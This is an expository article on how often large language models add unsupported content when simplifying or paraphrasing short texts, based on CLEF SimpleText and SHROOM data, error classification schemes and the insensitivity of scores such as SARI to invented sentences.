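# Unsupported content in short texts rewritten by large language models, and the effect of prompts and query terms

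## What a model is given when it rewrites a short text

Text simplification means rewriting a text to make it easier to understand without changing its meaning. It is usually intended for people with low literacy, non-native speakers and people with cognitive impairments. *Redefining Simplicity* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four kinds. Lexical simplification replaces hard words with familiar ones, and syntactic simplification breaks up difficult grammar. Sentence simplification rephrases one sentence at a time and can change both its structure and its content. Document simplification rewrites a whole text and has to preserve its order and logic. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do all four from a plain written instruction, and in the paper's tests the larger models outperformed older specialised systems at all four.

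A paraphrase puts the same meaning into other words, whether or not the result is easier to read. In both simplification and paraphrase, the model's output (the rewrite) may state only what the original sentence or passage (the source) supports. Rewrites sometimes contain statements that the source neither states nor implies. These statements are unsupported content, and they can be true or false.

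A summary has to be shorter than the original, but a simplification is sometimes longer, since explaining a technical term takes more words than using it. *Progressive Document-level Text Simplification via Large Language Models* (Fang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT tends to summarise long texts even when the prompt asks for a simplification. The study used Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children at different grade levels. In a sample of articles of about 818 tokens (words or pieces of words), the editors' versions were 768 to 833 tokens long and ChatGPT's were 308 to 352. One of the three prompts explained the difference between summarising and simplifying, but its outputs were still only 334 tokens long.

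A question does not contain its answer, so a model answering one has to bring in information from its training or from other documents. A user who asks for a rewrite wants no outside information, or only enough to explain a term. But the same model does both tasks by the same procedure.

### One token at a time

A language model produces its output one token after another. Fang and colleagues write this down for simplification as a product of probabilities:

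p(Y | X, θ) = p(y₁ | X, θ) × p(y₂ | y₁, X, θ) × … × p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, X, θ)

Here X is the source, Y is the rewrite, made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given X and the tokens already in the rewrite. The software picks one, adds it to the rewrite and runs the model again. It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

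In practice X is the whole prompt, including the source. Qiang and colleagues used a sentence-simplification prompt that begins with an instruction to make a sentence easier for non-native speakers of English. The model may replace complex words, delete unimportant information and split long sentences, but it must keep the main ideas "without altering its meaning". Three example pairs of complex and simple sentences follow, then the sentence to rewrite. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and every part, including the examples, can shift the probability of every token in the rewrite.

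An extra input is anything in the prompt besides the instruction and the source. Some extra inputs are included deliberately. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) describes a system that gives the model a complex sentence, the whole document around it and the sentence that follows, and has the model choose a strategy (rephrase, delete, split, ignore or merge) before it writes. Others are there because it is convenient to process several texts at once. *THM@SimpleText 2025* (2025) describes prompts that each contain ten texts, so each text has the other nine as extra input.

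The formula does not confine the rewrite to the source. No term in it sets the probability of an outside word to zero, and a useful simplifier must be able to use common words that the source lacks. Some older systems did nearly confine the rewrite to the source. DisSim, which Qiang and colleagues describe, applies 35 hand-written rules to the sentence. *EASSE* (Alva-Manchego, Scarton and colleagues, 2019) compared five systems that predate chatbots, and one of them, Hybrid, added almost no new words, though it also cut sentences to 57% of their length. A language model has no such rules. It keeps to the source only through a tendency learned in training, which is usually strong, and any reinforcement from the prompt. Its parameters also hold associations from all its training data, and any of these can raise the probability of a phrase that has no basis in the source. Once such a phrase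 is in the output, it becomes part of the context for the next token, just as the source is.

### The SimpleText track

Much of the quantitative evidence on unsupported content comes from SimpleText, a yearly exercise (a "track") at the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum (CLEF). The organisers publish texts, research teams submit their systems' outputs, known as runs, and the organisers score every run in the same way. *Overview of SimpleText 2021* (Ermakova, Bellot and colleagues, 2021) explains the track's purpose as helping non-experts, who tend to avoid scientific papers because the language is difficult and the papers assume background knowledge. They rely instead on shallower sources that often have commercial or political motives. The organisers proposed three steps to help them: select the passages worth showing, decide which background a reader needs, and rewrite the passages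 in simpler language.

The queries come from the selection step. *Overview of the CLEF 2022 SimpleText Task 1* (SanJuan, Huet and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for scientific abstracts that could illustrate, check or update a press article for general readers. The organisers picked 114 queries by hand from 40 articles, half from The Guardian and half from the technology site Tech Xplore, so the queries are a substitute for searches by real lay readers. For example, the query "patient data" came from an article headed "Patient data from GP surgeries sold to US companies". The organisers checked that each query could retrieve at least five relevant passages from a collection of more than 4.2 million English abstracts, most of them in computer science.

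The rewriting task then used the search results. In 2022 a search engine retrieved 116,763 sentences for these queries, and each sentence kept its query (Ermakova, SanJuan and colleagues, *Overview of the CLEF 2022 SimpleText Lab*, 2022). A query may match its sentence only loosely. One abstract that the organisers use as an example is about enlarging digital images. It was retrieved for a query whose other published results concern digital assistants, apparently because its first sentence mentions the display of a "Personal Digital Assistant", a kind of handheld computer. A model given such a query with the source receives a term almost unrelated to the paper.

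By 2024 the track had two rewriting tasks, one for single sentences and a new one for whole abstracts. Ermakova, Laimé and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF 2024 SimpleText Task 3*, list five fields in each sentence-level record:

- snt_id, an identifier for the sentence
- source_snt, the sentence to simplify
- doc_id, an identifier for the document it comes from
- query_id, an identifier for the query
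- query_text, the query itself ("drones", for a sentence about unmanned aerial vehicles)

Abstract-level records have abs_id and source_abs in place of the first two.

The organisers never quite settled how teams should use query_text. In 2022 they used the field's description to tell teams to simplify "with regard to this query", and the linguists who judged the outputs considered the query when rating lost information. *Overview of the CLEF 2023 SimpleText Task 3* (Ermakova, Bertin and colleagues, 2023) instead describes the field in terms of extracting difficult terms with regard to the query, and the 2024 description repeats this. That wording matches the track's separate task on spotting difficult terms, and the organisers may have copied it from there. Teams could pass the query to their models or leave it out. One team from the University of Zurich reported in 2023 that it had added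 "the original request" to its input.

The 2024 test set contains 578 sentences from 103 abstracts, each with a human simplification as a reference. The track's references come from master's students in technical writing and translation, or from a computer scientist and a professional translator working as a pair. Teams submitted 52 sentence-level runs and 31 abstract-level runs.

*Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1* (Bakker, Vendeville and colleagues, 2025) describes a new collection of biomedical abstracts from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews the evidence on medical treatments. Each record contains the text and the identifiers that locate it, but no longer a query. The organisers also set up a separate task on identifying and avoiding unwarranted additions. *CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Studying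 the effect of query terms with SimpleText data therefore requires records from 2024 or earlier.

### The standard scores

The track computes its scores with EASSE, the software package that Alva-Manchego and colleagues published, and four of them recur in the evidence.

SARI compares the words a system added, deleted and kept with those in human reference rewrites. For each operation, it calculates precision (for example, the share of the system's additions that are also in the references) and recall (the share of the references' additions that the system also made). It combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and averages the results over word sequences of different lengths, usually one to four words. In the 2024 sentence-level task, the best run scored 43.6 out of 100, and an unchanged copy of the source scored 12.0.

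BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the references. It gives higher scores to rewrites that change little of the source. In 2024, the unchanged source scored 19.8, while the run with the best SARI scored 10.7.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates the US school grade a reader needs, using only average sentence length and syllables per word. The 2024 sources scored 13.7, roughly university level, and the human references scored 8.9. A short sentence lowers the score even if it is ungrammatical or unrelated to the source.

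The additions proportion is the share of words in a rewrite that are "in the output but not in the original" (*Unsupervised Sentence Simplification via Dependency Parsing*, 2022). A value above zero is normal because rewording can introduce new words without adding information, and the human references of 2024 averaged 0.27. In the image-enlargement abstract, for example, the human simplification of "The experimental results are shown and evaluated" is "The experiment's results are presented and analyzed". Three of its seven words (43%) are new, but it contains no new information.

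### What a short source leaves out

A model given a single sentence has little context for it. The abstracts in the 2024 test set average between five and six sentences, so a sentence-level record leaves out most of the text that would explain an abbreviation or identify "the method". Fang and colleagues point out that when a system simplifies a document one sentence at a time, the reassembled text can lose coherence.

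Human editors face the same gap and fill it from the surrounding text. In a 2021 example from Ermakova and colleagues, editors changed "The learning classifiers are applied for classification" to "The machine learning algorithms are applied to detect image manipulation" because they knew the article was about exposing tampered images. A model given only the sentence could keep the vague word or add a specific use based on its training, and a wrong addition would read as smoothly as the editors' correct detail.

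The model may also restate all of a short source within a dozen words or so. If the software does not then pick the end token, the model keeps writing with little left in the source to draw on. In an example from the 2022 overview, the source is a fifteen-word sentence on the importance of information in clinical decisions. The output repeats nearly all of it, adds that such information is often hard to come by, and then gives the telephone number of the Samaritans, a British helpline.

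Ermakova and colleagues show the same thing happening several times in one team's version of the image-enlargement abstract, which they picked as an extreme case. The model mostly kept the source sentences or edited them lightly, and added a new sentence after several of them. The last addition begins "Our methods are designed to help people with mental health problems". The model left the sentence about experimental results intact but followed it with an invented finding: "The results are compared to other studies and found to be inconclusive." Of the 19 words in the two sentences together, 8 do not occur in the source sentence, so the additions proportion is 42%, one point below that of the human version that added no content.

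## Deciding which additions are errors

A judge has to compare what the original and the rewrite state, because counting new words cannot distinguish an invented finding from a harmless rewording. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) compare texts fact by fact in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. In "The method uses a neural network", the method is the subject, "uses" is the relation and the network is the object.

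Long sentences need to be split because they can be partly right. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a daily struggle with water in the Netherlands. The source mentions the delta where the Meuse, the Rhine and the Scheldt reach the sea. In the paraphrase, the struggle is "because of the Meuse, Rhine, Scheldt, Noord, Voer and Dieze". The struggle is in the source, but the last three rivers are not. The paraphrase also adds the cause, since the source names the rivers only to show where the delta is.

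A judge can take a rewrite through these steps:

1. Set aside any remarks to the user, such as "Here's the simplified sentence".
2. Split the rest into claims, each small enough to be wholly right or wholly wrong.
3. Look for each claim in the source. It passes if the source states it or if it follows from what the source states.
4. Compare each remaining claim with the source again. It may contradict the source, give a narrower version of something in it, explain one of its terms, or have nothing to do with it.
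5. Check whether the claim is true, and decide whether the intended reader needs it.

Truth is the last thing to check because the source often doesn't contain enough information to establish it. A judge who starts by asking whether a sentence sounds right will accept true claims that the source doesn't support. The judge also has to decide in advance how much text counts as the source. When the human editors in 2021 changed "classification" to "detect image manipulation", the article supported the change but the original sentence did not.

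A medical example in *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of simplification across English and French, contains several kinds of addition. The text is about cardiotocography (CTG), a recording of a fetus's heart rate and the activity of the womb. The human reference calls CTG on admission a "commonly used test". The model spelled out the abbreviation, which explains a term, and wrote "screening test", which is narrower than "test". It also added that the test takes place "when the mother arrives in the delivery room", although "on admission" implies only that she has arrived, not where. The study compared the output with the human reference and not with the source, so the example shows only that the human version lacks these details.

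### What counts as support

SHROOM, a 2024 competition on detecting hallucinations (fluent output that is wrong or unsupported), used much the same rule as step 3. The organisers collected 4,000 model outputs, 1,000 of them paraphrases, and paid five people to judge each one (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024, *SemEval-2024 Task 6*). The annotators saw the output beside a reference text and answered one question: "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?" For a paraphrase, the source can serve as the reference. The guidelines summarise a hallucination as output that is "more specific than it should be".

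Under this rule, leaving something out is not a hallucination. In the guidelines' example, the reference is "I can't do it alone. You have to help me." and the output is "I can't do it alone." The output omits the second sentence but adds nothing unsupported. Gogoulou and colleagues express the rule as entailment, meaning that if the source is true, the paraphrase must be true as well. Given "it is cold and wet", the paraphrase "it is cold" passes, while "it is cold and windy" and "it is not cold and wet" both fail. A rewrite can pass and still be a poor paraphrase, because the rule doesn't test whether the paraphrase also entails the source.

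The rule also covers changes that add no length. The SHROOM organisers unanimously counted "The study of trees" as a hallucination when the reference was "The worship of trees". They allow inferences, so "my tie is blue" is acceptable if the reference says that the tie is the colour of the sky. They also unanimously accepted "When was the last time you saw him?" as a paraphrase of "When did you see him?", although a strict test of logical entailment might reject it because it hints at more than one meeting.

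People apply the rule differently. SHROOM's annotators were split on 29% to 32% of the items, depending on the part of the dataset. One doubtful case depended on whether "cigarette" means only tobacco or anything that people smoke. Gogoulou and colleagues report much better agreement among three annotators on English paraphrases, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the material was different. For some of the SHROOM paraphrases, the organisers had pushed the model towards longer outputs to provoke hallucinations. So the share of doubtful cases depends on the outputs and the annotators as well as on the rule.

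Some additions are so slight that no rule can settle whether they are errors. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), a study of added content in translations, leaves open whether "and hoping" is an error in "keeping our fingers crossed and hoping that". The added words only repeat what the idiom already means.

### Fourteen classes of error

SHROOM is a yes-or-no task. SimpleText classifies the faults in a rewrite, using a scheme that Vendeville and colleagues developed and applied to simplifications from the 2024 track. The scheme has 14 classes in four groups, and a sentence can have several labels.

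| Group | Class | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Fluency | A1. Random generation | A random string of words or numbers |
| | A2. Syntax error | Syntax so faulty that the text makes no sense |
| | A3. Contradiction | A rewrite that contradicts itself |
| | A4. Punctuation or grammar error | Slips that do not hinder comprehension |
| | A5. Redundancy | Needless repetition |
| B. Alignment | B1. Format misalignment | Missing tags or formatting symbols |
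| | B2. Prompt misalignment | Unneeded tags, or an extra question, source text or answer |
| C. Information | C1. Factuality hallucination | A fact that conflicts with general knowledge but not directly with the source |
| | C2. Faithfulness hallucination | A fact that contradicts the source |
| | C3. Topic shift | Facts that are off the topic |
| D. Simplification | D1.1. Overgeneralization | A broader concept in place of the original, which distorts the statement |
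| | D1.2. Overspecification | A narrower concept in place of the original, which distorts the statement |
| | D2.1. Loss of informative content | Missing facts that the reader needs |
| | D2.2. Out-of-scope generation | New facts that the reader does not need |

Most of the examples in the scheme start from a sentence that describes autonomous vehicles as the focus of academic and industrial research. If the rewrite adds that these vehicles can fly, the addition is a factuality hallucination, because the claim is false but does not contradict the source. If the rewrite says that researchers are "not at all interested" in them, it contradicts the source and is a faithfulness hallucination. A digression about KITT, the autonomous car in a television show, is out-of-scope generation. In an example of topic shift, the prompt also contains a sample simplification about drones, and the model rewrites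 that sample instead of the sentence about vehicles. The example of overspecification uses a different source, about a study of the effect of climate change on wildlife, and the rewrite replaces "wildlife" with "polar bears".

In practice the classes overlap, and two judges can use the same labels to count different things. The scheme reserves "faithfulness hallucination" for contradictions, but Gogoulou and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any output that is inconsistent with the source, even if the output is true. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (2025), by a team in the 2025 track, includes a prompt for labelling sentences with the scheme's classes. The prompt defines a faithfulness hallucination as information "not supported by the source", and random generation as "unrelated content" rather than a random string.

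The term "over-specificity" causes similar confusion. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), which has models restate opinions from citizen consultations, uses it for a detail that is in the original text but that the human annotator removed. In SimpleText, "overspecification" instead means content that the original text does not support.

Vendeville and colleagues also define the classes as sets. Let S be the facts in the source, G the facts in the rewrite and I the facts that are important for the purpose of the simplification. Then:

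out-of-scope generation = G − I

clarification = (G ∩ I) − S

The minus sign removes one set from another, and G ∩ I means the facts in both G and I. A clarification is a new fact that the reader needs, and is not an error. The definitions assume that everything in the source is true and that every important fact is true and on topic. Any false or off-topic fact therefore lies outside I. Under the formula, every factuality hallucination, faithfulness hallucination and topic shift is also out-of-scope generation. The formula also includes unimportant facts that the model copied from the source, although the accompanying text limits out-of-scope generation to new facts.

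The appendix, which gives the full definitions and examples, differs again. It defines out-of-scope generation as information unrelated to the task of simplifying, such as an opinion or question about the source, a translation or a continuation. It defines topic shift as material about the task or the prompt, so an invented remark on a third subject fits the formal definition of topic shift but not the one in the appendix. The entry for overspecification begins correctly but then lists the signs of overgeneralization, apparently copied from the entry above.

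Agreement was poor for the error classes that overlap most. Five annotators labelled the same 104 sentences, and Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, was 0.02 for the Information group, 0.26 for the Simplification group and 0.45 for Alignment, where the faults are easier to see. A judge who needs dependable results should first record whether the source supports each claim, and treat the specific error class as supplementary.

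None of the 14 classes is specifically for leaked chatter. It could count as prompt misalignment, which covers stray tags and extra answers, or as topic shift, which in the appendix covers text about simplification. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) includes a record that opens with "Here's the simplified sentence" and continues with a child's account of web cookies as "special tiny helpers". The whole record is labelled "spurious", although only the opening is chatter.

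By 2026 the SimpleText track had a different list for this task. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) gives the five types as leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. Condrey's system searched for phrases typical of chatbots, such as "hope this helps", "Certainly!" and "Great question". These phrases make no claim about the source's subject, so they look careless but rarely mislead anyone.

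### The image-enlargement abstract

The rewrite of the image-enlargement abstract adds four sentences. The first follows the announcement of a new method for enlarging images: "It will involve using a combination of high-speed imaging and high-resolution video." A judge who sees only the matching source sentence can neither confirm nor contradict this. But two sentences later in the abstract, the judge would learn that the method calculates the new pixels with a neural network, which is a reason to call the addition a faithfulness hallucination.

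After the source's remark that enlargement exaggerates jagged edges, the model added, "This is especially true when the image is enlarged, as in this case." The addition mostly repeats the source's remark, and "this case" refers to nothing, so redundancy is the closest class.

The sentence about inconclusive results contains two claims. The claim that the results "are compared to other studies" has some basis, since the abstract ends by mentioning a comparison of the paper's methods with conventional ones. But the abstract reports no outcome, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the results were inconclusive. Because there is no contradiction, that claim is not a faithfulness hallucination as the scheme defines one. It doesn't conflict with general knowledge either, since general knowledge doesn't cover this experiment. If the experiment succeeded, the claim is false, but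 a judge would have to read the full paper to find out. The only class left is out-of-scope generation, which also includes the digression about KITT, even though this claim could make a reader dismiss the research.

Models also invent conclusions when rewriting texts other than this abstract. *The GDN-CC Dataset* examined 100 model outputs that human annotators had corrected and found that 72% of the errors were added analysis or conclusions, even though the prompts specifically forbade additions.

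The last added sentence, about helping people with mental health problems, ends "not just as a way to cure them". Neither the help nor the implied cure has any support. This is a topic shift under the formal definition, but under the appendix it is one only if mental health came up somewhere in the prompt. Under the 2025 team's prompt, it would be random generation. The uncertain label matters little here, because any reader will notice that the subject has changed. The inconclusive results are more dangerous because they look like an ordinary part of an abstract.

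An addition can also reuse words from the source. Ermakova and colleagues describe a simplified abstract on digital tools for people with Parkinson's disease. Its last sentence contains a promise of "advice on how to manage consultant work". The source mentions consultant work only as a setting in which practitioners can apply a design approach. A judge who only searched the source for the key words would find them and might accept the sentence.

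### Explanations that the source does not contain

An explanation of a technical term is often unsupported content, but some readers cannot follow the text without one. *Elaborative Simplification* (2020) cites earlier research which found that added explanations helped language learners and other readers, and that unfamiliar concepts made texts harder to understand. *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion* (Wu, Sheffield and colleagues, 2023) examines about 1,300 explanations added by human writers and treats each as the answer to a question that the text implicitly raises. *Med-EASi* (2023), a dataset of simplified medical texts, puts added definitions and other extra information in a separate category from insertions that only change the style or fix errors.

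The SimpleText organisers accept part of this argument. Ermakova and colleagues warn that the additions their software flags may include helpful background. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues note that some cases they call errors can be acceptable in a simplification.

The objection is that the source does not support the explanation. A lay reader of a simplified abstract cannot tell which sentences come from the researchers and which from the model, and will probably trust them equally. The explanation may also be wrong. One output in the 2025 data contains a claim to have explained the complex terms, followed by a definition of "next-generation model" as "a new and improved plan". "Plan" is a doubtful translation of "model" in most scientific papers, and the lay readers for whom the explanation was written are the least likely to notice.

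Even with a category for clarifications, judges can disagree about an addition, because a clarification has to be both true and important. The source may not show whether a new fact is true, and the fact's importance depends on the audience. Vendeville and colleagues point out that a simplification for language learners can omit technical details that a non-expert needs to understand the same document. An added definition could therefore be a clarification for the non-expert but out-of-scope generation for the language learner, so a judge has to know who the rewrite is for.

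Some explanations pass even the SHROOM test. The organisers allow the step from "the colour of the sky" to "blue", which relies on common knowledge. By the same reasoning, a rewrite could call drones "aircraft without a pilot on board", since that is what the word means, but it could not add that drones are cheap, which is a separate fact. The boundary is not sharp, and SHROOM's guidelines do not discuss explanations inside paraphrases.

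A more practical way to classify additions is by where a judge could check them. A judge can verify a definition in a dictionary or reference work, but can verify a claim about what a study did or found only in the paper. It is therefore reasonable to accept a definition if the intended readers need it and someone has checked it, and to reject an unsupported claim about the study even if readers need the information. An accepted definition that goes beyond the source is still unsupported content, and a judge should count it separately from the errors.

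## How often rewrites contain unsupported content

Published rates of unsupported content range from zero to almost 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how studies count it. For the same 782 scientific abstracts, one SimpleText rule flagged at most 15% of any system's rewritten abstracts, while another flagged about 90% of the rewritten sentences. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used, the unit counted and the model that produced the text.

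### Sentences that match nothing in the source

The SimpleText organisers began counting unsupported content in 2023. Ermakova and colleagues used software that aligned each rewrite with its source and flagged output sentences that "do not share a single token with the input".

The organisers seem to apply the rule loosely. In their example, they mark the invented sentence about inconclusive results as a whole inserted sentence, although it repeats "the", "results", "are" and "and" from its source. A literal reading would catch very little, since two English sentences on the same subject nearly always share a word such as "the". The alignment probably uses each source word only once, so after the first output sentence has been matched to the source's words, a second has none left to match. If so, the check would mostly find sentences that a model added after it had finished rewriting the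 source.

In 2024 Ermakova and colleagues repeated the check, using up to 4,797 inputs for most runs. Of 36 sentence-level runs, 17 (47%) had unmatched sentences for at least 10% of their inputs, 14 (39%) for at least 20%, and 7 (19%) for at least half. A year earlier, only 4 of 31 runs had exceeded 20%, and most were at 0% or 1%.

For whole abstracts, the organisers checked only the end of the rewrite, because longer texts are harder to align. None of the 17 abstract-level runs exceeded 15%, but that figure does not count sentences invented in the middle of an abstract. There is some reason to check the end, because such errors tend to cluster towards the end of generated documents. Condrey built sentence position into a detector for the 2026 track for this reason.

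### How well the 2024 counts hold up

A few teams account for most of the rise from 4 runs to 14, so it does not necessarily mean that quality fell sharply. The figures count runs, so a team that submits ten variants of a system counts ten times. Five of the seven runs above 50% came from the University of Zurich, which submitted ten. In four of those five, the output averaged between 3.4 and 4.8 times the length of the source, so it must have contained more than a rewrite. In the fifth, the output was usually a single sentence about two-thirds as long as the source. The check cannot show whether a short sentence that matches nothing is an invention or a paraphrase in entirely different words.

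The other two runs above 50% are odder. The check flagged 4,788 of 4,797 outputs from an LSTM, a kind of neural network that predates today's language models, and 5,575 of 5,576 from DistilBERT, a small older model. Yet the DistilBERT outputs were almost exactly as long as their sources, and their similarity score, which is based on the number of edits between two texts, was 0.95 out of 1. They cannot each have contained an invented sentence of any substantial length. The scoring software also counted three sentences in the output for every one in the source. Most likely, stray punctuation or spacing broke the text into pieces, some of which matched nothing. Ermakova and colleagues warn that unusual formatting can upset the alignment "even systematically".

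Three more entries, all at 22%, are doubtful. Two of them appear under different team names but have the same count (169 of 779) and identical scores on the training data, so they are almost certainly one set of outputs. The third comes from one of the same teams. Only 5% of the words in its test outputs were new, so it is unlikely that 22% of them contained whole invented sentences. Two other teams also share a count, 80 of 779. The published list has 38 entries, but the text gives 36 runs. Without the two apparent duplicates, 15 of 36 runs reach the 10% mark, instead of 17 of 38.

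Of the 14 runs above 20%, nine remain after excluding the LSTM, the DistilBERT run and the three entries at 22%, and these nine come from three teams. In 2024, then, a few teams' systems produced extra sentences very often, while others hardly ever did on the same inputs. For example, eight runs that the publisher Elsevier made with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, each had between 32 and 50 flagged inputs, or 0.7% to 1.0%.

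The rate can differ widely between teams using the same model. In 2023, two teams used BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model. The check flagged 135 of the first team's 245 outputs and none of the second team's 245. The second team's rewrites stayed much closer to their sources, with a similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the first team's.

The check also misses additions. One source sentence in the 2023 data lists what people can do with AEGIS, an app for managing wildfires. A system replaced the whole list with "the aegis app is available for download on the google play store". This output would pass because it is a single sentence and shares the app's name with the source. The claim is probably false, since another source sentence describes the app as running on Windows Phone. Because the check misses real additions and flags harmless text, the flagged share could be higher or lower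 than the true rate.

### The 10% rule

For the 2025 task on spotting additions, the organisers had to label every output sentence and adopted a much stricter rule. Vendeville and colleagues called a sentence spurious if the alignment left more than 10% of its tokens unmatched. They applied this rule to outputs from earlier years of the track. In the data for systems with access to the source, 12,115 of 13,514 training sentences (89.6%) and 3,033 of 3,379 test sentences (89.8%) were spurious by this rule.

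Under this rule, one unmatched token makes any sentence of nine tokens or fewer spurious. Human editors replace far more than 10% of the words, and in the 2024 references 27% were new. The rule would label as spurious both the human sentence about the image experiment, which has three new words out of seven, and the invented finding that the results were inconclusive. One record that the organisers print with a spurious label is the fragment "system and present our results.", which hardly makes a claim.

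Another example comes from an abstract about using bacterial immune systems for computation. The model changed "We propose the" to "We suggest that", which is harmless. It also replaced "design an enhancement to" with "found that", which presents something the researchers built as something they discovered. The rule counts both edits as unmatched tokens. The 90% figure is therefore best understood as the share of sentences with noticeable rewording, and it gives almost no indication of how many of them would mislead a reader.

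### What human judges found

People can recognise a harmless synonym, so their counts come closer to measuring unsupported content. For the 2023 track, a master's student and a university translator compared 425 rewrites with their sources and found false or unsupported information in 25 (5.9%). They also recorded 10 topic shifts and 7 insertions of unnecessary detail, the other two labels that Ermakova and colleagues associate with hallucination. A rewrite could have several labels, so the three together affect at most 42 rewrites (9.9%). Omissions of essential details were more common, at 62.

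The 425 rewrites came from only 22 source sentences, so one awkward source could shift the total noticeably, and the count combines results from many teams' systems. The overview also gives 31% as the share of rewrites without any distortion. That looks like a mistake, because the judges rated severity only for distorted rewrites, and they rated 132 of the 425, or 31%.

The 2025 test data contains a larger human-labelled sample of 2,659 rewrites. Annotators labelled these with the 14 error classes and found 820 free of any error (30.8%, although Vendeville and colleagues print 30.1%). The other 1,839 had at least one error, but the classes include bad punctuation, repetition, missing formatting and lost content, none of which adds a claim. So 69% is an upper limit on the share with unsupported content, and the true share is probably much lower. A count of each class would not be much more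 reliable, because annotators agreed poorly on the Information group.

*An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification* (Wu and Arase, 2024) provides the clearest figures from human annotation for a named model. Wu and Arase compared the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with Control-T5, an older model trained specifically for simplification. Each model produced 900 rewrites of sentences from Wikipedia and news articles. Three graduate students, all advanced learners of English, marked the errors and then spent 24 hours in joint sessions settling their disagreements.

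Wu and Arase define a hallucination as incorrect or unrelated information that is absent from the original sentence. Annotators found 10 hallucinations in GPT-4's rewrites and 43 in Control-T5's, or roughly 1.1% and 4.8% of rewrites, since the same error seldom occurred twice in one rewrite. Hallucinations were a small share of GPT-4's errors. Of its 900 rewrites, 182 had some error, most often a word that was harder than the original or one that changed the meaning.

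The 1.1% rate is low partly because unsupported content can be counted under other labels. In one of Wu and Arase's examples, the football club Gimnasia hires "famed Colombian trainer Francisco Maturana, and then Julio César Falcioni". The rewrite says the club hires "two famous Colombian trainers", which adds the unsupported claims that Falcioni is famous and Colombian. Wu and Arase classify this error as altered meaning. GPT-4 made 83 errors of that type, and if every one introduced an unsupported claim, the rate would be about 10%, so the true rate is somewhere between 1.1% and 10%.

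The label can also be too broad. Their example of a hallucination is a rewrite of a quotation about a comic-book character, "Fray is not done, Fray is coming back." The rewrite adds that "the story is not yet finished", which is arguably just an interpretation of "Fray is not done".

*Translate or Simplify First* reports a higher rate from a manual count. Annotators found 41 additions in 500 rewrites by GPT-3.5-Turbo (8.2%), with 4 to 14 per hundred depending on how the prompt combined translation and simplification. This rate may be inflated because the annotators compared outputs with human references, so they could have counted a detail as an addition when the model kept it from the source but the human editor dropped it. Students separately compared outputs with the source and rated the amount of added information from 1 to 5. No prompt averaged above 1.28, but agreement among the students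 on this question was poor (kappa = 0.19).

### Why SARI barely reacts to additions

A system can score well on SARI, the main score in the track, with almost any rate of invented sentences. SARI combines separate scores for kept, deleted and added words. An invented sentence made of new words doesn't change the scores for kept and deleted words, and it can lower only the precision part of the score for added words.

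Suppose a rewrite has ten new words, and three of them are among the eight new words in the human reference. Then:

precision = 3/10, recall = 3/8

addition score = 2 × 0.3 × 0.375 / (0.3 + 0.375) = 0.33

If the model then appends an invented sentence with ten more new words, none of them in the reference, precision falls to 3/20, recall stays the same, and the addition score falls to 0.21. Addition is one of three components, so SARI for single words drops by about 4 points out of 100. The full score also averages over sequences of two, three and four words. New sequences of that length rarely match the reference, so their addition scores are already close to zero and can barely fall. If they are exactly zero, the invented sentence lowers the full score by 1 point.

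A harmless rewording with ten unmatched words costs the same point. A false claim made mostly of words from the source costs less.

The track's results fit this arithmetic. In 2024 the check flagged 3% of inputs for one Zurich run and 61% for another, but their SARI scores were close, at 39.3 and 39.6. When the University of Amsterdam removed the flagged sentences from a 2023 run, lowering its rate from 28% to zero, SARI rose by less than half a point. In a more extreme case, a 2024 University of Western Brittany run with a small Phi model produced outputs that averaged 18 times the length of their sources, yet its SARI of 36.8 was within seven points of the best run's.

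BLEU falls more than SARI when a rewrite adds a lot of text, because text that matches nothing in the reference dilutes the matches. The Phi run had a BLEU score of 0.6. In their 2023 overview, Ermakova and colleagues treat BLEU as almost as insensitive as SARI, which seems right for a single extra sentence but not for output as long as the Phi run's. BLEU is still a poor test for additions, because it also penalises ordinary rewording.

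Readability scores can improve when a model adds short sentences. The Phi run reached a grade level of 8.7, slightly easier than the human references. The DistilBERT run reached 5.9, apparently because its text was in three times as many pieces. Invented text can also get good difficulty ratings from people. A student who rated complexity from 1 (best) to 7 gave the invented sentence about the Google Play store a 1 for both syntax and vocabulary.

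SARI can still serve its original purpose. Wu and Arase report that it agrees with human evaluation, and that the common automatic scores can separate systems of clearly different quality. They also found that these scores are not sensitive enough to judge outputs that are already good. An otherwise accurate rewrite with one invented clause is such an output.

An invented sentence lowers a SARI score by only about a point, which is easy to overlook when people use SARI to choose a system. Wu and Arase selected GPT-4's prompts by their SARI scores, and the best and worst prompts differed by 3.6 to 8.3 points, depending on the dataset.

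### Rates for particular models

For the 2025 track, Vendeville and colleagues automatically checked biomedical text simplified by newer models. They looked for an extra sentence at the end of the output, after all of the source had been matched. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, added such a sentence for 394 of 9,160 source sentences (4.3%). A second Llama system, which planned each simplification before writing it, added one for 206 (2.2%).

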